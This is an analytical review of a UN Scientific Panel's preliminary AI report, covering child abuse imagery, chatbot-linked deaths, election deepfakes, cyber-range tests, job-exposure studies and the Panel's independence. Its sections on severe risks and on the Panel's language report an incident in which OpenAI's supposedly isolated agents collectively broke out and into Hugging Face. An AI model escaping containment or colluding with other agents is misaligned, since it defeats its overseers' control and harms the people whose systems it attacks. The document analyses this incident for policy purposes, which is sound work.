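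Later figures suggest an increase. The Internet Watch Foundation found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline in its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 they made 420 reports of images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made without AI, and reports may have risen because more children had heard of the service.

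The hotline's figure in the thousands is consistent with the survey's figure of a million. If a boy makes a fake nude of a classmate and shows it to his friends, a hotline may never learn of it, but the girl may tell an interviewer. Together, the two sources support the claim that this abuse is widespread, but it is unclear how fast it is growing.

### Chatbots and deaths

The Panel's summary links sycophantic chatbots to "documented deaths". Later the Panel writes, more carefully, that court cases allege chatbots' failures led to deaths. The deaths are certain, but the courts have not yet decided whether the chatbots caused them.

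The Panel's main example comes from testimony that Megan Garcia gave to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Her 14-year-old son had become absorbed in a sexual fantasy with a companion chatbot. When he told it he was in severe distress, it stayed in character and did not tell him that it wasn't human or suggest that he get help. In their last messages it encouraged him to "come home" to it, and he then took his own life. No company could defend such a response to a distressed child, whether or not he would have lived without the chatbot.

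It is less clear that the fault was sycophancy. A chatbot that flatters its users and one that will not break character may need different fixes, even if developers built both to keep people talking.

Cases like this come from families who found the conversations and went to court or spoke in public. They can show how a chatbot fails, but not how often. Over a billion people now use chatbots every week. Worldwide, more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 90,000 of the billion users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, there would be 900 more deaths, and most of them would probably not appear in a list of lawsuits. If chatbots lowered the risk by 1%, by comforting lonely people at night, no family would know that a chatbot had prevented a death.

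Both possibilities are plausible. The Panel cites studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as contact with another person did. It also cites a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI makes people more dependent on it. The court cases are enough to justify fixing obvious failures now, since a developer doesn't need mortality statistics before training a model to stop role-playing when a child is in danger. But the cases don't establish how large this harm is compared with others.

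### Deepfakes and elections

The Panel reports that researchers identified 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or planned to hold them in 2024. The true number of deepfakes must be much larger, since anyone with a phone could make one, and researchers are likely to miss those that circulate in private groups or in languages they don't read.

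The overlap with elections is also less striking than it looks, because more than 70 countries held or planned national elections in 2024, and many of the 38 countries would have been among them by chance. Fakes of public figures aren't always part of a campaign either, since fraudsters also use them to sell bogus investments. Most importantly, the tally doesn't cover who saw the fakes or whether anyone voted differently because of them.

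The Panel refers in one passage to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates, but in its fuller account it is more cautious and acknowledges that experts disagree about the examples. In the most dramatic example, which isn't really about deepfakes, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after allegations of online interference, including claims that a platform had shown one candidate's content to test accounts several times more often than a rival's. The platform disputed those claims, and the legal argument continues.

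Laboratory evidence is stronger, though it concerns conversation rather than fake videos. In one experiment, a model optimised for persuasion moved the views of opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. A shift that large would decide almost any real election, but the experiment included no opposing arguments, and real voters have weeks to change their minds again. Of these three recorded harms, harm to elections has the weakest evidence of actual damage. Still, an election lost to a fake is very hard to rerun, so a government could reasonably prepare for that possibility without waiting for proof.

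### The cost of going without AI

Nobody records the harm of missing out on AI, so researchers have to estimate it from places where people have used AI. The Panel cites work in Kenya in which patients did better when clinical staff had an AI tool to support their decisions. It also describes projects in 12 countries that used early warnings to send cash or food before a crisis. Households in these projects ate more varied meals and were less likely to skip meals or sell possessions.

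These results can't simply be applied to a country with no AI. The Panel notes that tools which pass clinical tests can fail where they don't suit local infrastructure or patients' circumstances. An early warning is useless to a government with no cash to send, and another nurse or a grain store might help more there than a model would. Supporters of putting the AI divide first therefore have to show that AI would help people more than these ordinary uses of the same money. They can probably show this for eye screening in a country that already has clinics.

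### Severe risks since July 2026

The Panel published its report on 1 July 2026, so it could not consider later evidence. In August, after investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had taken part in it together.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published further evidence on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Its testers had hardened a simulated company network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was 168 dollars. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the Institute's small, weakly defended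 network until April.

The test was easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff fought back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A bank with security engineers working overnight would be a harder target, but a small hospital might not be. The low cost also makes repeated attempts practical. An attacker who fails 99 times out of 100 could make a thousand attempts for $168,000 and still get into ten networks.

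How much this changes the case for putting severe risks first depends on the risk. A large cyberattack by AI is no longer speculative and now looks like something governments should expect. The evidence on biological weapons has changed little since the Panel assessed it. Bengio and colleagues named three conditions for loss of control: capability, a propensity to misuse it, and opportunity. The December results are evidence about capability. OpenAI's agents met all three conditions on a small scale, but people did not permanently lose control of them. Anyone who thought agents would never behave this way outside a contrived experiment should now reconsider. Neither event provides much evidence about the chance of human extinction.

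The incident also makes it harder to separate recorded harms from possible ones. It is a recorded harm to two companies and the best available warning of something worse.

### Same facts, different rankings

Institutions can agree on every estimate and still rank the harms differently. In an invented example, a fund can pay for only one of three programmes that cost the same. To compare them, its staff count a death as 1, the loss of a person's sight as 0.3 and the abuse of a child through faked images as 0.1.

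| Programme | Effect in one year | Weight per person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping faked sexual images | Spares 20,000 children | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| AI eye screening in clinics | Saves the sight of 10,000 patients | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Testing dangerous models | Cuts the chance of a disaster that kills 50 million people from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

The last score is the reduction in probability, 1 in 10,000, multiplied by 50 million deaths. A body that multiplies probability by harm would therefore pay for the testing. One that puts present victims first would choose the first programme, because children are suffering this abuse today, and would put the testing last, because the disaster has no victims yet. A development agency might choose the clinics because it expects rich countries to pay for the testing anyway.

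The ranking depends heavily on the staff's assumptions. If the disaster is ten times less likely than they assumed, and testing still removes a tenth of the risk, the score for testing falls from 5,000 to 500 and testing comes last. Experts' estimates of the likelihood of loss of control differ by far more than a factor of ten. The ranking also depends on how much weight the staff give each harm, and no scientist can tell them which weight is correct. If they count the abuse of a child as 0.3, the same as losing one's sight, the first programme scores 6,000 and ranks highest.

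Starting from present victims avoids both problems, but the programme against faked images would mostly protect next year's victims, who can't be named today any more than the people who might die in a disaster can. We can be almost certain, though, that faked images will have victims next year. So part of the apparent moral disagreement is about how much confidence to require before acting. The rest is about a duty to children who have already suffered, who need help and need the images taken down, whatever else the fund pays for. OHCHR's severity test doesn't fit neatly on either side, since it covers future harms but a low probability doesn't offset a harm's severity.

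Governments might do better to rank measures rather than harms. A ban on apps that make nude images of real people needs no further evidence and few specialists. A team that can test frontier models may take years to build, so a government that waits for a disaster before hiring will have it too late. Some measures also serve several priorities. CADE reports that the IWF wants companies to test image generators for misuse before releasing them, and people who worry about cyberattacks want much the same for agents. The hardest choices will be about where specialists should work, because someone who can examine a frontier model could also adapt one for a clinic.

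### Evidence that would narrow the gap

For abuse imagery, the most useful step would be to repeat the survey in the same countries with the same question to measure a trend. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) calls the evidence on children and AI sparse and says adoption is far outpacing it. Hotlines could also publish how many images their analysts could not classify, which would show whether a falling count meant less abuse or more convincing fakes.

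Developers hold the best evidence on how chatbots affect users. When a company changes a model to make it less sycophantic, it could release the new version to some users a few weeks before the rest and compare how often the two groups show signs of a crisis. Most such comparisons could use messages about self-harm, since deaths are too rare. Outside researchers would need access to the results, with strong protection for users' privacy, because a company has little reason to publish bad ones. To study elections, researchers need data on what a random sample of voters saw, which only the platforms can provide.

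On severe risks, the UK AI Security Institute could rerun its test with safeguards on and human defenders at work. Few people could still call the danger remote if the models succeeded, and governments would have a good reason to spend on defenders first if the models failed every time. Mandatory incident reports would help with loss of control. One breakout by OpenAI's agents is weak evidence of how often breakouts happen, but several years of reports would show whether breakouts per hour of agent work were becoming rarer as developers improved their methods.

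Researchers could measure the harm from the AI divide by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen districts a year before others, and spending the same sum on nurses or equipment in the districts that wait. Few studies compare a tool with other uses of the same money, although finance ministers have to make that comparison every year.

Better evidence would reduce the disagreement over probabilities, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh a child's humiliation against a small change in the risk of a disaster. Institutions could at least publish how much weight they give each harm and say in advance what findings would change their ranking. A child protection agency might name the level of AI cyber capability at which it would accept shifting money to model testing. A scientist who ranks loss of control first might say how many years without an AI escaping human control would change her mind.

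## What the assessments say about work and inequality

The institutions agree that AI will change work, but they disagree about which changes would be harmful. The ILO, in which unions and employers sit alongside governments, worries about worse jobs as well as lost ones. The World Bank lends to developing countries and fears that they will miss the gains. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), its announcement of this year's flagship study, the Bank says AI could help these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. For the Panel, the "core unresolved question" is who captures the surplus. If a country lost a tenth of its clerical jobs while its output grew, the ILO would see a serious problem, the World Bank might consider the growth worth the lost jobs, and the Panel would ask who received the extra income.

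### Exposure is not job loss

Most headline figures on AI and jobs measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist. Suppose an accounts clerk spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week entering invoices, matching payments to orders and writing reminders, all of which a model could do. She spends the other 16 hours settling disputes by phone and explaining the books to auditors. Measured by time, her job is 60% exposed.

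Suppose her employer has ten such clerks, and AI saves each of them only half of those 24 hours because someone still has to check the results. The office saves 120 hours a week, the equivalent of three full-time jobs. The employer could dismiss three clerks. It could also wait for three to leave and not replace them, which would avoid dismissals but leave three fewer jobs for young applicants. If lower prices bring in about 43% more business, the office will need all ten clerks again. Or the clerks may spend the saved time chasing debts that nobody used to have time for. The job is 60% exposed in all of these cases, and would be even if the employer never bought the software.

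The ILO's research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) explains how much estimates of exposure depend on the method. Older measures of automation identified low-paid routine work as exposed, while newer ones based on AI's capabilities identify analytical, administrative and managerial jobs. According to the ILO, all of these measures rely on fixed descriptions of current tasks and don't account for whether using AI would be profitable. The Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026) quotes the researchers on exposure scores: "They should not be used to forecast job losses."

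### Three sets of estimates

Researchers built the ILO's current index, published in 2025, from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. They surveyed 1,640 workers about how far AI could automate such tasks, had experts check the scores and used AI models to help score the rest. For each occupation, they calculated the average score and how much the scores varied. A high average with little variation suggests that AI could do nearly the whole job. If the scores vary widely, AI could do some tasks while a person does the others, perhaps more productively.

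About a quarter of the world's workers have jobs with some exposure by this measure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category, according to the summary of the index in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Párraga Pérez, 2025). The jobs counted in the UN News headline *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) therefore include many that AI would only partly change, as the rest of the headline makes clear.

The IMF's 2024 paper gives a higher figure, with about 40% of jobs worldwide exposed to AI. Its economists compared the abilities each occupation requires with what AI can do, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median. They then considered features of the work, such as responsibility for other people's safety, that make employers less likely to let AI work alone. On this basis they expected roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit from AI.

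The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) separates jobs at risk of automation from jobs that AI could make more productive. The table gives its estimates as reported in Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026).

| Estimate | What it counts | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2025 | Jobs with some exposure to generative AI | 11% (low-income) | 34% (high-income) |
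| IMF, 2024 | Jobs highly exposed to AI | 26% (low-income) | 60% (advanced economies) |
| World Bank, 2026 | Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% (developing) | 14.2% (high-income) |
| World Bank, 2026 | Jobs that AI could make much more productive | 16.2% (developing) | 18.7% (high-income) |

Rich countries score higher on exposure to AI mainly because more of their people work in offices. Generative AI handles text, figures and code, which take up most of a clerk's day but very little of a farmer's. The gap between rich and developing countries is large for jobs that AI could automate and small for jobs it could improve. By the World Bank's figures, developing countries have more than three jobs that AI could improve for each one it could automate, while rich countries have 1.3.

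*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a background study for the World Bank's report, gives reasons to doubt that AI will benefit poor countries as much as that ratio suggests. It found that workers whose jobs AI could automate mostly have internet access, even in poor countries, but many of the workers it could help do not. In Latin America, nearly half of the jobs that could benefit lack basic digital technology. A call centre could therefore replace its staff well before a village health worker got a useful AI assistant.

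Their other reason is that the indices probably overstate AI's effect in poor countries, whether good or bad. An index gives an accountant in Accra the same score as one in Oslo. But generative AI mainly affects non-routine analysis, and in surveys covering 46 countries, workers in developing countries reported doing much less of it, even in occupations with high exposure scores.

Gmyrek and colleagues are still worried about office jobs in poor countries, because they make up a large share of the good jobs there. In today's rich countries, clerical work helped many women into paid employment. If AI does that work before poor countries have created the jobs, few people will be dismissed, and layoff counts will not include the women who would have been hired.

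### Young workers in the United States

The Panel contrasts two studies of what has happened so far. The American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The Panel reported a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. In the paper's August 2026 revision, which uses data to June 2026, the fall is 19%.

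The 19% is how far these young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

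The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This is a reason to be careful with announcements that blame AI for layoffs. The Panel also warns that such announcements may exaggerate what a company's AI can do.

Some evidence suggests that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and found that the declines in young workers' employment were in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) rejects a popular alternative explanation, higher interest rates, as a poor fit for the fall in entry-level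 hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is a more serious difficulty. Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to about 9 points when the researchers allow for how many people in each occupation have degrees. It shrinks to about 8 points when they also allow for interest rates and remote work, and that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons other than AI. But AI mostly affects graduate work, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI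 caused.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

Unlike the American team, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who uses AI. With Denmark's statistical office, they surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, from software developers to teachers. Their late-2024 survey reached 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared since November 2022.

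Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but the records show that they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Without the before-and-after comparison, the difference would have looked like an effect of AI. After allowing for the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found average effects on pay and hours close to zero, and could rule out any larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

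Work did change. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, like the clerks who started chasing debts. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often a better-paid one, but these moves were too few to raise average pay.

### Can both studies be right?

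The Panel reads the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The Danish paper gives little support for this, because Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones. More importantly, early-career employment also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing.

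Humlum and Vestergaard found that the early-career share of employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The share, about 8%, dropped by roughly 0.6 percentage points in two years. They calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of this drop, or less than a quarter.

The American team compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while the Danish team compared workplaces within the same exposed occupations. If every law firm in Copenhagen stopped hiring trainees because its partners expected AI to do the trainees' work soon, trainee jobs would disappear at firms with and without chatbots. The Danish method would then find no difference, while the American method would show a large gap. The Danish team names such hiring freezes, along with the state of the economy, as possible causes.

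The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end when most people used AI as a chatbot, before agents could do much office work. But the American gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, only seven months after the Danish records end, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The studies are compatible if entry-level hiring has weakened in exposed occupations in both countries for reasons beyond firms' actual use of AI. Neither study shows how much of the decline AI caused, and a government that copied Denmark's labour laws to protect its young workers would be acting on very little evidence.

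### Forecasts of growth

The forecasts the Panel collects differ by a factor of ten or more. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.71% over ten years. He assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy, that using it would be profitable for 23% of those tasks within a decade, and that it would cut their cost by about 15%. Multiplying these three figures gives about 0.7%.

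Goldman Sachs forecast a 7% rise in world output over a decade. Acemoglu's own formula gives a productivity gain almost as large, 6%, if AI could affect 40% of tasks, firms used it for half of those and costs fell by 30% on them. His assumptions about what AI can do rest on early studies of chatbots and now look too low, since agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. His caution about how quickly firms will find AI worth paying for has held up better.

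A third forecast, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assumes that machines eventually do every task. In this scenario, output rises about tenfold. Once machines do more than about 80% of tasks, real wages fall sharply, and workers' share of national income drops from around 60% towards zero. The result depends on there being no essential task left that only people can do. The Panel cites other work on how such bottlenecks hold back growth. For example, if AI cut the time to discover a drug from two years to a day, patients would still wait eight years for it to be tested.

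The Panel also cites a survey of economists and other experts, whose typical forecast was 1.2% a year by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advances rapidly. The main text presents these figures as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but its footnote describes total productivity growth. American productivity of this kind has long grown by around 1% a year, so if the footnote is right, the economists typically expect AI to add only a few tenths of a percentage point. They disagreed more about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress than about how fast AI would progress.

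Weak results so far don't settle which forecast is right. Economists describe a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend money and time on training and reorganisation, and output rises only later. The Danish workplaces fit this pattern, but they would look much the same if the gains never came. Anyone who relies on the J-curve should therefore give a date by which they expect to see the gains.

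### Who gets the income

AI could make pay more equal among people who do the same job, because in several experiments it helped the least skilled most. The Panel expects it could also widen the gaps between firms, between countries, and between workers and owners of capital. A few companies control the chips, computing power and leading models, so other firms will have to pay them. The same help that benefits less skilled workers may also reduce hiring of beginners, because a firm may hire only one junior if AI lets that person do the work of two.

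The exposed occupations are also unusually well paid. The Panel suggests that this may reverse the politics of automation, which used to threaten factory workers most. Lawyers and analysts may be better able to get protection from governments than factory workers were, and customers would then miss out on cheaper advice.

The Panel notes that a shift of income from labour to capital would also affect public budgets in countries that rely on taxing labour. In a hypothetical country with a national income of 100, workers receive 60 and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in total. The table shows how tax revenue changes if AI reduces workers' share of national income to half and tax rates stay the same.

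| Case | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Workers' share falls to half, no growth | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| The same, with 7% growth | 16.1 | 8 | 24.1 |
| The same, with 7% growth, but all extra capital income goes to untaxed owners abroad | 16.1 | 6 | 22.1 |

Growth on the scale that Goldman Sachs forecast would roughly close the budget gap if the owners lived and paid tax in the country. If they didn't, revenue would fall by about 8% even though the economy had grown, while more people might need unemployment benefits and retraining. The government could tax capital more heavily, but foreign AI companies can often book their profits elsewhere. Taxes on spending would be easier to collect, but they would fall on workers whose pay had just dropped.

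If AI moves income from wages to capital, middle-income countries that fund pensions and health care from payroll taxes and buy their AI from abroad probably have more to lose than the poorest countries, which collect little tax from wages because most people there work informally. The Panel shows what such a shift would do to budgets, but it does not show that AI has already caused one.

### Measurements that would settle it

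The quickest way to resolve the dispute over young workers would be to repeat the Danish study with records up to 2026 and run a similar one in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks American employment by age and exposure, but doesn't show which firms use AI. If the gap were much wider at firms that had adopted AI early, AI would be the likely cause. If it were the same at all firms, researchers would have to ask employers why they had stopped hiring, since fear of AI and a weak economy can have the same effect on payroll data.

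For developing countries, the most useful addition would be regular surveys of what people do at work, including informal work, to replace scores borrowed from richer economies. These surveys could show whether a country's call centres were losing jobs before its clinics and farms had benefited.

Answering the fiscal question requires figures on labour's share of income, by industry, and on where AI companies' profits end up. The Panel wants national statistical offices to get more data from AI developers, with protection for users' privacy, so that the offices can link AI use to wages, productivity and trade. If labour's share held steady for several years in the industries that use AI most, the case for fiscal concern would be much weaker. If it fell fastest in those industries, finance ministries would have a reason to change what they tax while they were still collecting most of their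 current revenue.

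## How far the assessments can be trusted

The Panel has made some claims that are stronger than its sources support. It described AI-made abuse imagery as "increasing exponentially" when the count it cited had risen by 14% in a year, and its summary presented court allegations about chatbots as "documented deaths". Before acting on its *Preliminary Report*, governments need to know how carefully the members worked and whether anyone with a stake in the findings could have influenced them.

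### Accuracy

The Panel's 40 members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report lists nearly 400 references, so readers can trace most of its claims. The Panel describes it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which is still to come.

The haste shows in small mistakes. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60%, compared with 1940, and only for the United States. The Panel also reports that the number of security flaws fixed each month in the Firefox browser rose by 1,000%, from 20 or 30 to 423, which is in fact a rise of at least 1,300%. Neither mistake changes a conclusion, and the Firefox one understates the Panel's own case, so carelessness is a more likely cause than bias. The chapters are generally more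 reliable than the summary, but unfortunately many ministers will read only the summary.

### Money and interests

A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. The report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions and does not distinguish money from in-kind support. The amounts matter because losing a donor who covers half the budget could stop the work, while losing one who covers a twentieth would have little effect. The critics find it awkward that a body which warns about the power of a few rich countries and firms depends on three rich countries and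 a technology fortune, but they say none of this is evidence of capture.

The Panel's best reply is that its rules keep donors and officials away from the text. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN University employs the staff who help with drafting, but they answer to the Panel on content. According to the Panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings. These rules address direct orders, but they do less to stop a member from softening a sentence because the Panel will need the donor's money again next year. Tucker and colleagues therefore want governments to pay into a common pool.

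The *FAQ* also states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It does not explain who reads the disclosures or what happens if someone finds a conflict. The public can see only the short biographies on the *Panel Members* page. By early December 2026 the Panel did not appear to have published any declarations of interests, donor amounts or full rules of procedure.

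Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The European Union (2025) is stricter with its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of every company that provides AI systems. The UN's choice does bring in people who know things about frontier models that outsiders don't. Four members can't outvote 36, but a group that works by consensus seldom votes, and four determined people can strongly influence how a paragraph is worded.

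Interests can also be non-commercial. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer alternatives to today's AI agents. In September he said the OpenAI incident raised serious questions about how developers train such agents. He may well be right, and he held this view before he founded LawZero, but readers should know about the connection. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, justifies its rules on the grounds that an allegation of bias can undermine a report however competent its writers are.

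Tucker and colleagues describe how three other bodies handle disclosure. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database. The WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC, the climate panel, keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critics favour public, itemised declarations, and their own article includes one. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Omidyar has given money to both the Panel and the website that published the article. Their disclosure is a few lines long, and the Panel could publish something similar for each member within weeks.

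### What the consensus hides

The Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this hides the disagreements that the Panel has a mandate to document. A sentence about loss of control would read the same whether 38 members accepted it and two rejected it, or 22 accepted it and 18 reluctantly let it pass. A government should treat these two cases very differently.

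The Panel's preliminary report describes disagreement among outside experts, for example about economic growth and about which elections AI has affected. It also lists the gaps in its evidence. Listing them is honest, but the list covers whole subjects, so a reader can't use it to judge how well supported a particular sentence is.

The IPCC uses set terms to describe its findings, so that "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to adopt similar terms and to explain what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. Probabilities would often be guesswork for AI, but the panel's members could at least record how many of them doubted a finding and why.

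The critics are right that the Panel has not explained how it chose or ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because the Panel happened to include a specialist in it. They also write that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some prominent members, and treats the harms of existing systems thinly. This criticism is weaker, because the summary begins its account of risks with abuse imagery and chatbots' effects on mental health, and whole chapters deal with languages, schools and work.

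They also accuse the Panel of dwelling on the weakness of governance instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. The Panel does call existing instruments fragmented and insufficient, but it also writes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. It cites more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a basis for human rights impact assessments.

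### Evidence from the companies

The Panel warns that developers mostly test their own models, but it relies on developers for some of its evidence. It took the share of code that AI writes from a post by Google's chief executive, and its account of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found rests partly on Anthropic's announcement. Tucker and colleagues give benchmark scores and the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete as examples of this reliance. These are weaker examples, because the Panel took the scores largely from Epoch AI, a research group, and the doubling time comes from METR, which is independent of the companies.

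The Panel's warning about cyberattacks has held up well, even though some of the evidence for it came from a company that gained from the publicity. Companies have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do and to play down the harm they cause, so Anthropic's description of its model's skill deserves some suspicion, while OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into another company deserves less. There is also evidence from outside the AI companies. The Firefox figures come from Mozilla engineers, who make the browser and had to fix the flaws, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests in December then showed other models breaking into a hardened network.

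The Panel could deal with most of this objection by stating whether each figure comes from the developer, from outsiders who had the developer's help, or from a fully independent source. It can't leave out the developers' evidence, because for many frontier models there is hardly any other evidence.

### People in the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), a researcher in AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the Panel's language. He traces how people have gradually disappeared from official definitions of AI.

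| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives", with no mention of people | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The same as the OECD's in 2023 | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
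| The Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems "perceive, learn and act" with "varying degrees of autonomy" |

Salvaggio argues that the Panel's wording affects how governments assign blame. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", as if the trait arose on its own. Salvaggio says companies trained their models on human ratings that rewarded flattery, and executives released the results because their business depends on keeping users engaged. The Panel's wording may lead a minister to look for a technical fix rather than ask who approved the release.

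The change in definitions is better justified than he allows. Training can produce goals that nobody chose, as the coin-collecting agent showed. If a law covered only systems with "human-defined objectives", a company could argue that its misbehaving agent wasn't covered. A definition also doesn't settle who is responsible. The EU AI Act dropped "human-defined" too, yet it places detailed duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

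Salvaggio himself quotes the Panel's finding that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". The Panel also writes that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and releases. His criticism applies better to particular sentences than to the whole report. It is strongest on the workers who label data and moderate content, whom the report mentions mainly as a "bottleneck" in the supply of training data and as an item in the list of supply chain questions that need more study.

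In its September 2026 brief, the Panel seems to accept this point. It explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows "from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, find this inadequate and quote a later passage in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. They regard what agents write to themselves and each other as plausible text, not evidence of intentions. In their view, OpenAI's agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it, and only weak rules against shortcuts. They would have preferred a brief about corporate liability.

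The Panel acknowledged the company's part in the incident. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". The brief discusses liability as an established way to make those responsible pay, but notes that causation is hard to prove and that losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

Identifying the technical cause would not excuse any negligence by OpenAI, but it matters for what the company should do next. If a badly built test environment was the whole problem, a better one would solve it. If the training also produced agents that look for ways out, a better environment might contain them only until they became more capable. A court would want to know which was true before deciding what reasonable care required.

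### The comparison with the climate panel

The Panel's supporters and critics both measure it against the IPCC, which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The table draws on Oweke, Tucker and colleagues, and the Panel's own account.

| | IPCC | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Governments' role in the text | They review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line | None |
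| Who sets the working rules | A plenary of all member states | The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| Members' interests | Confidential disclosure, which a standing committee reviews | Compulsory disclosure, with no published declarations |

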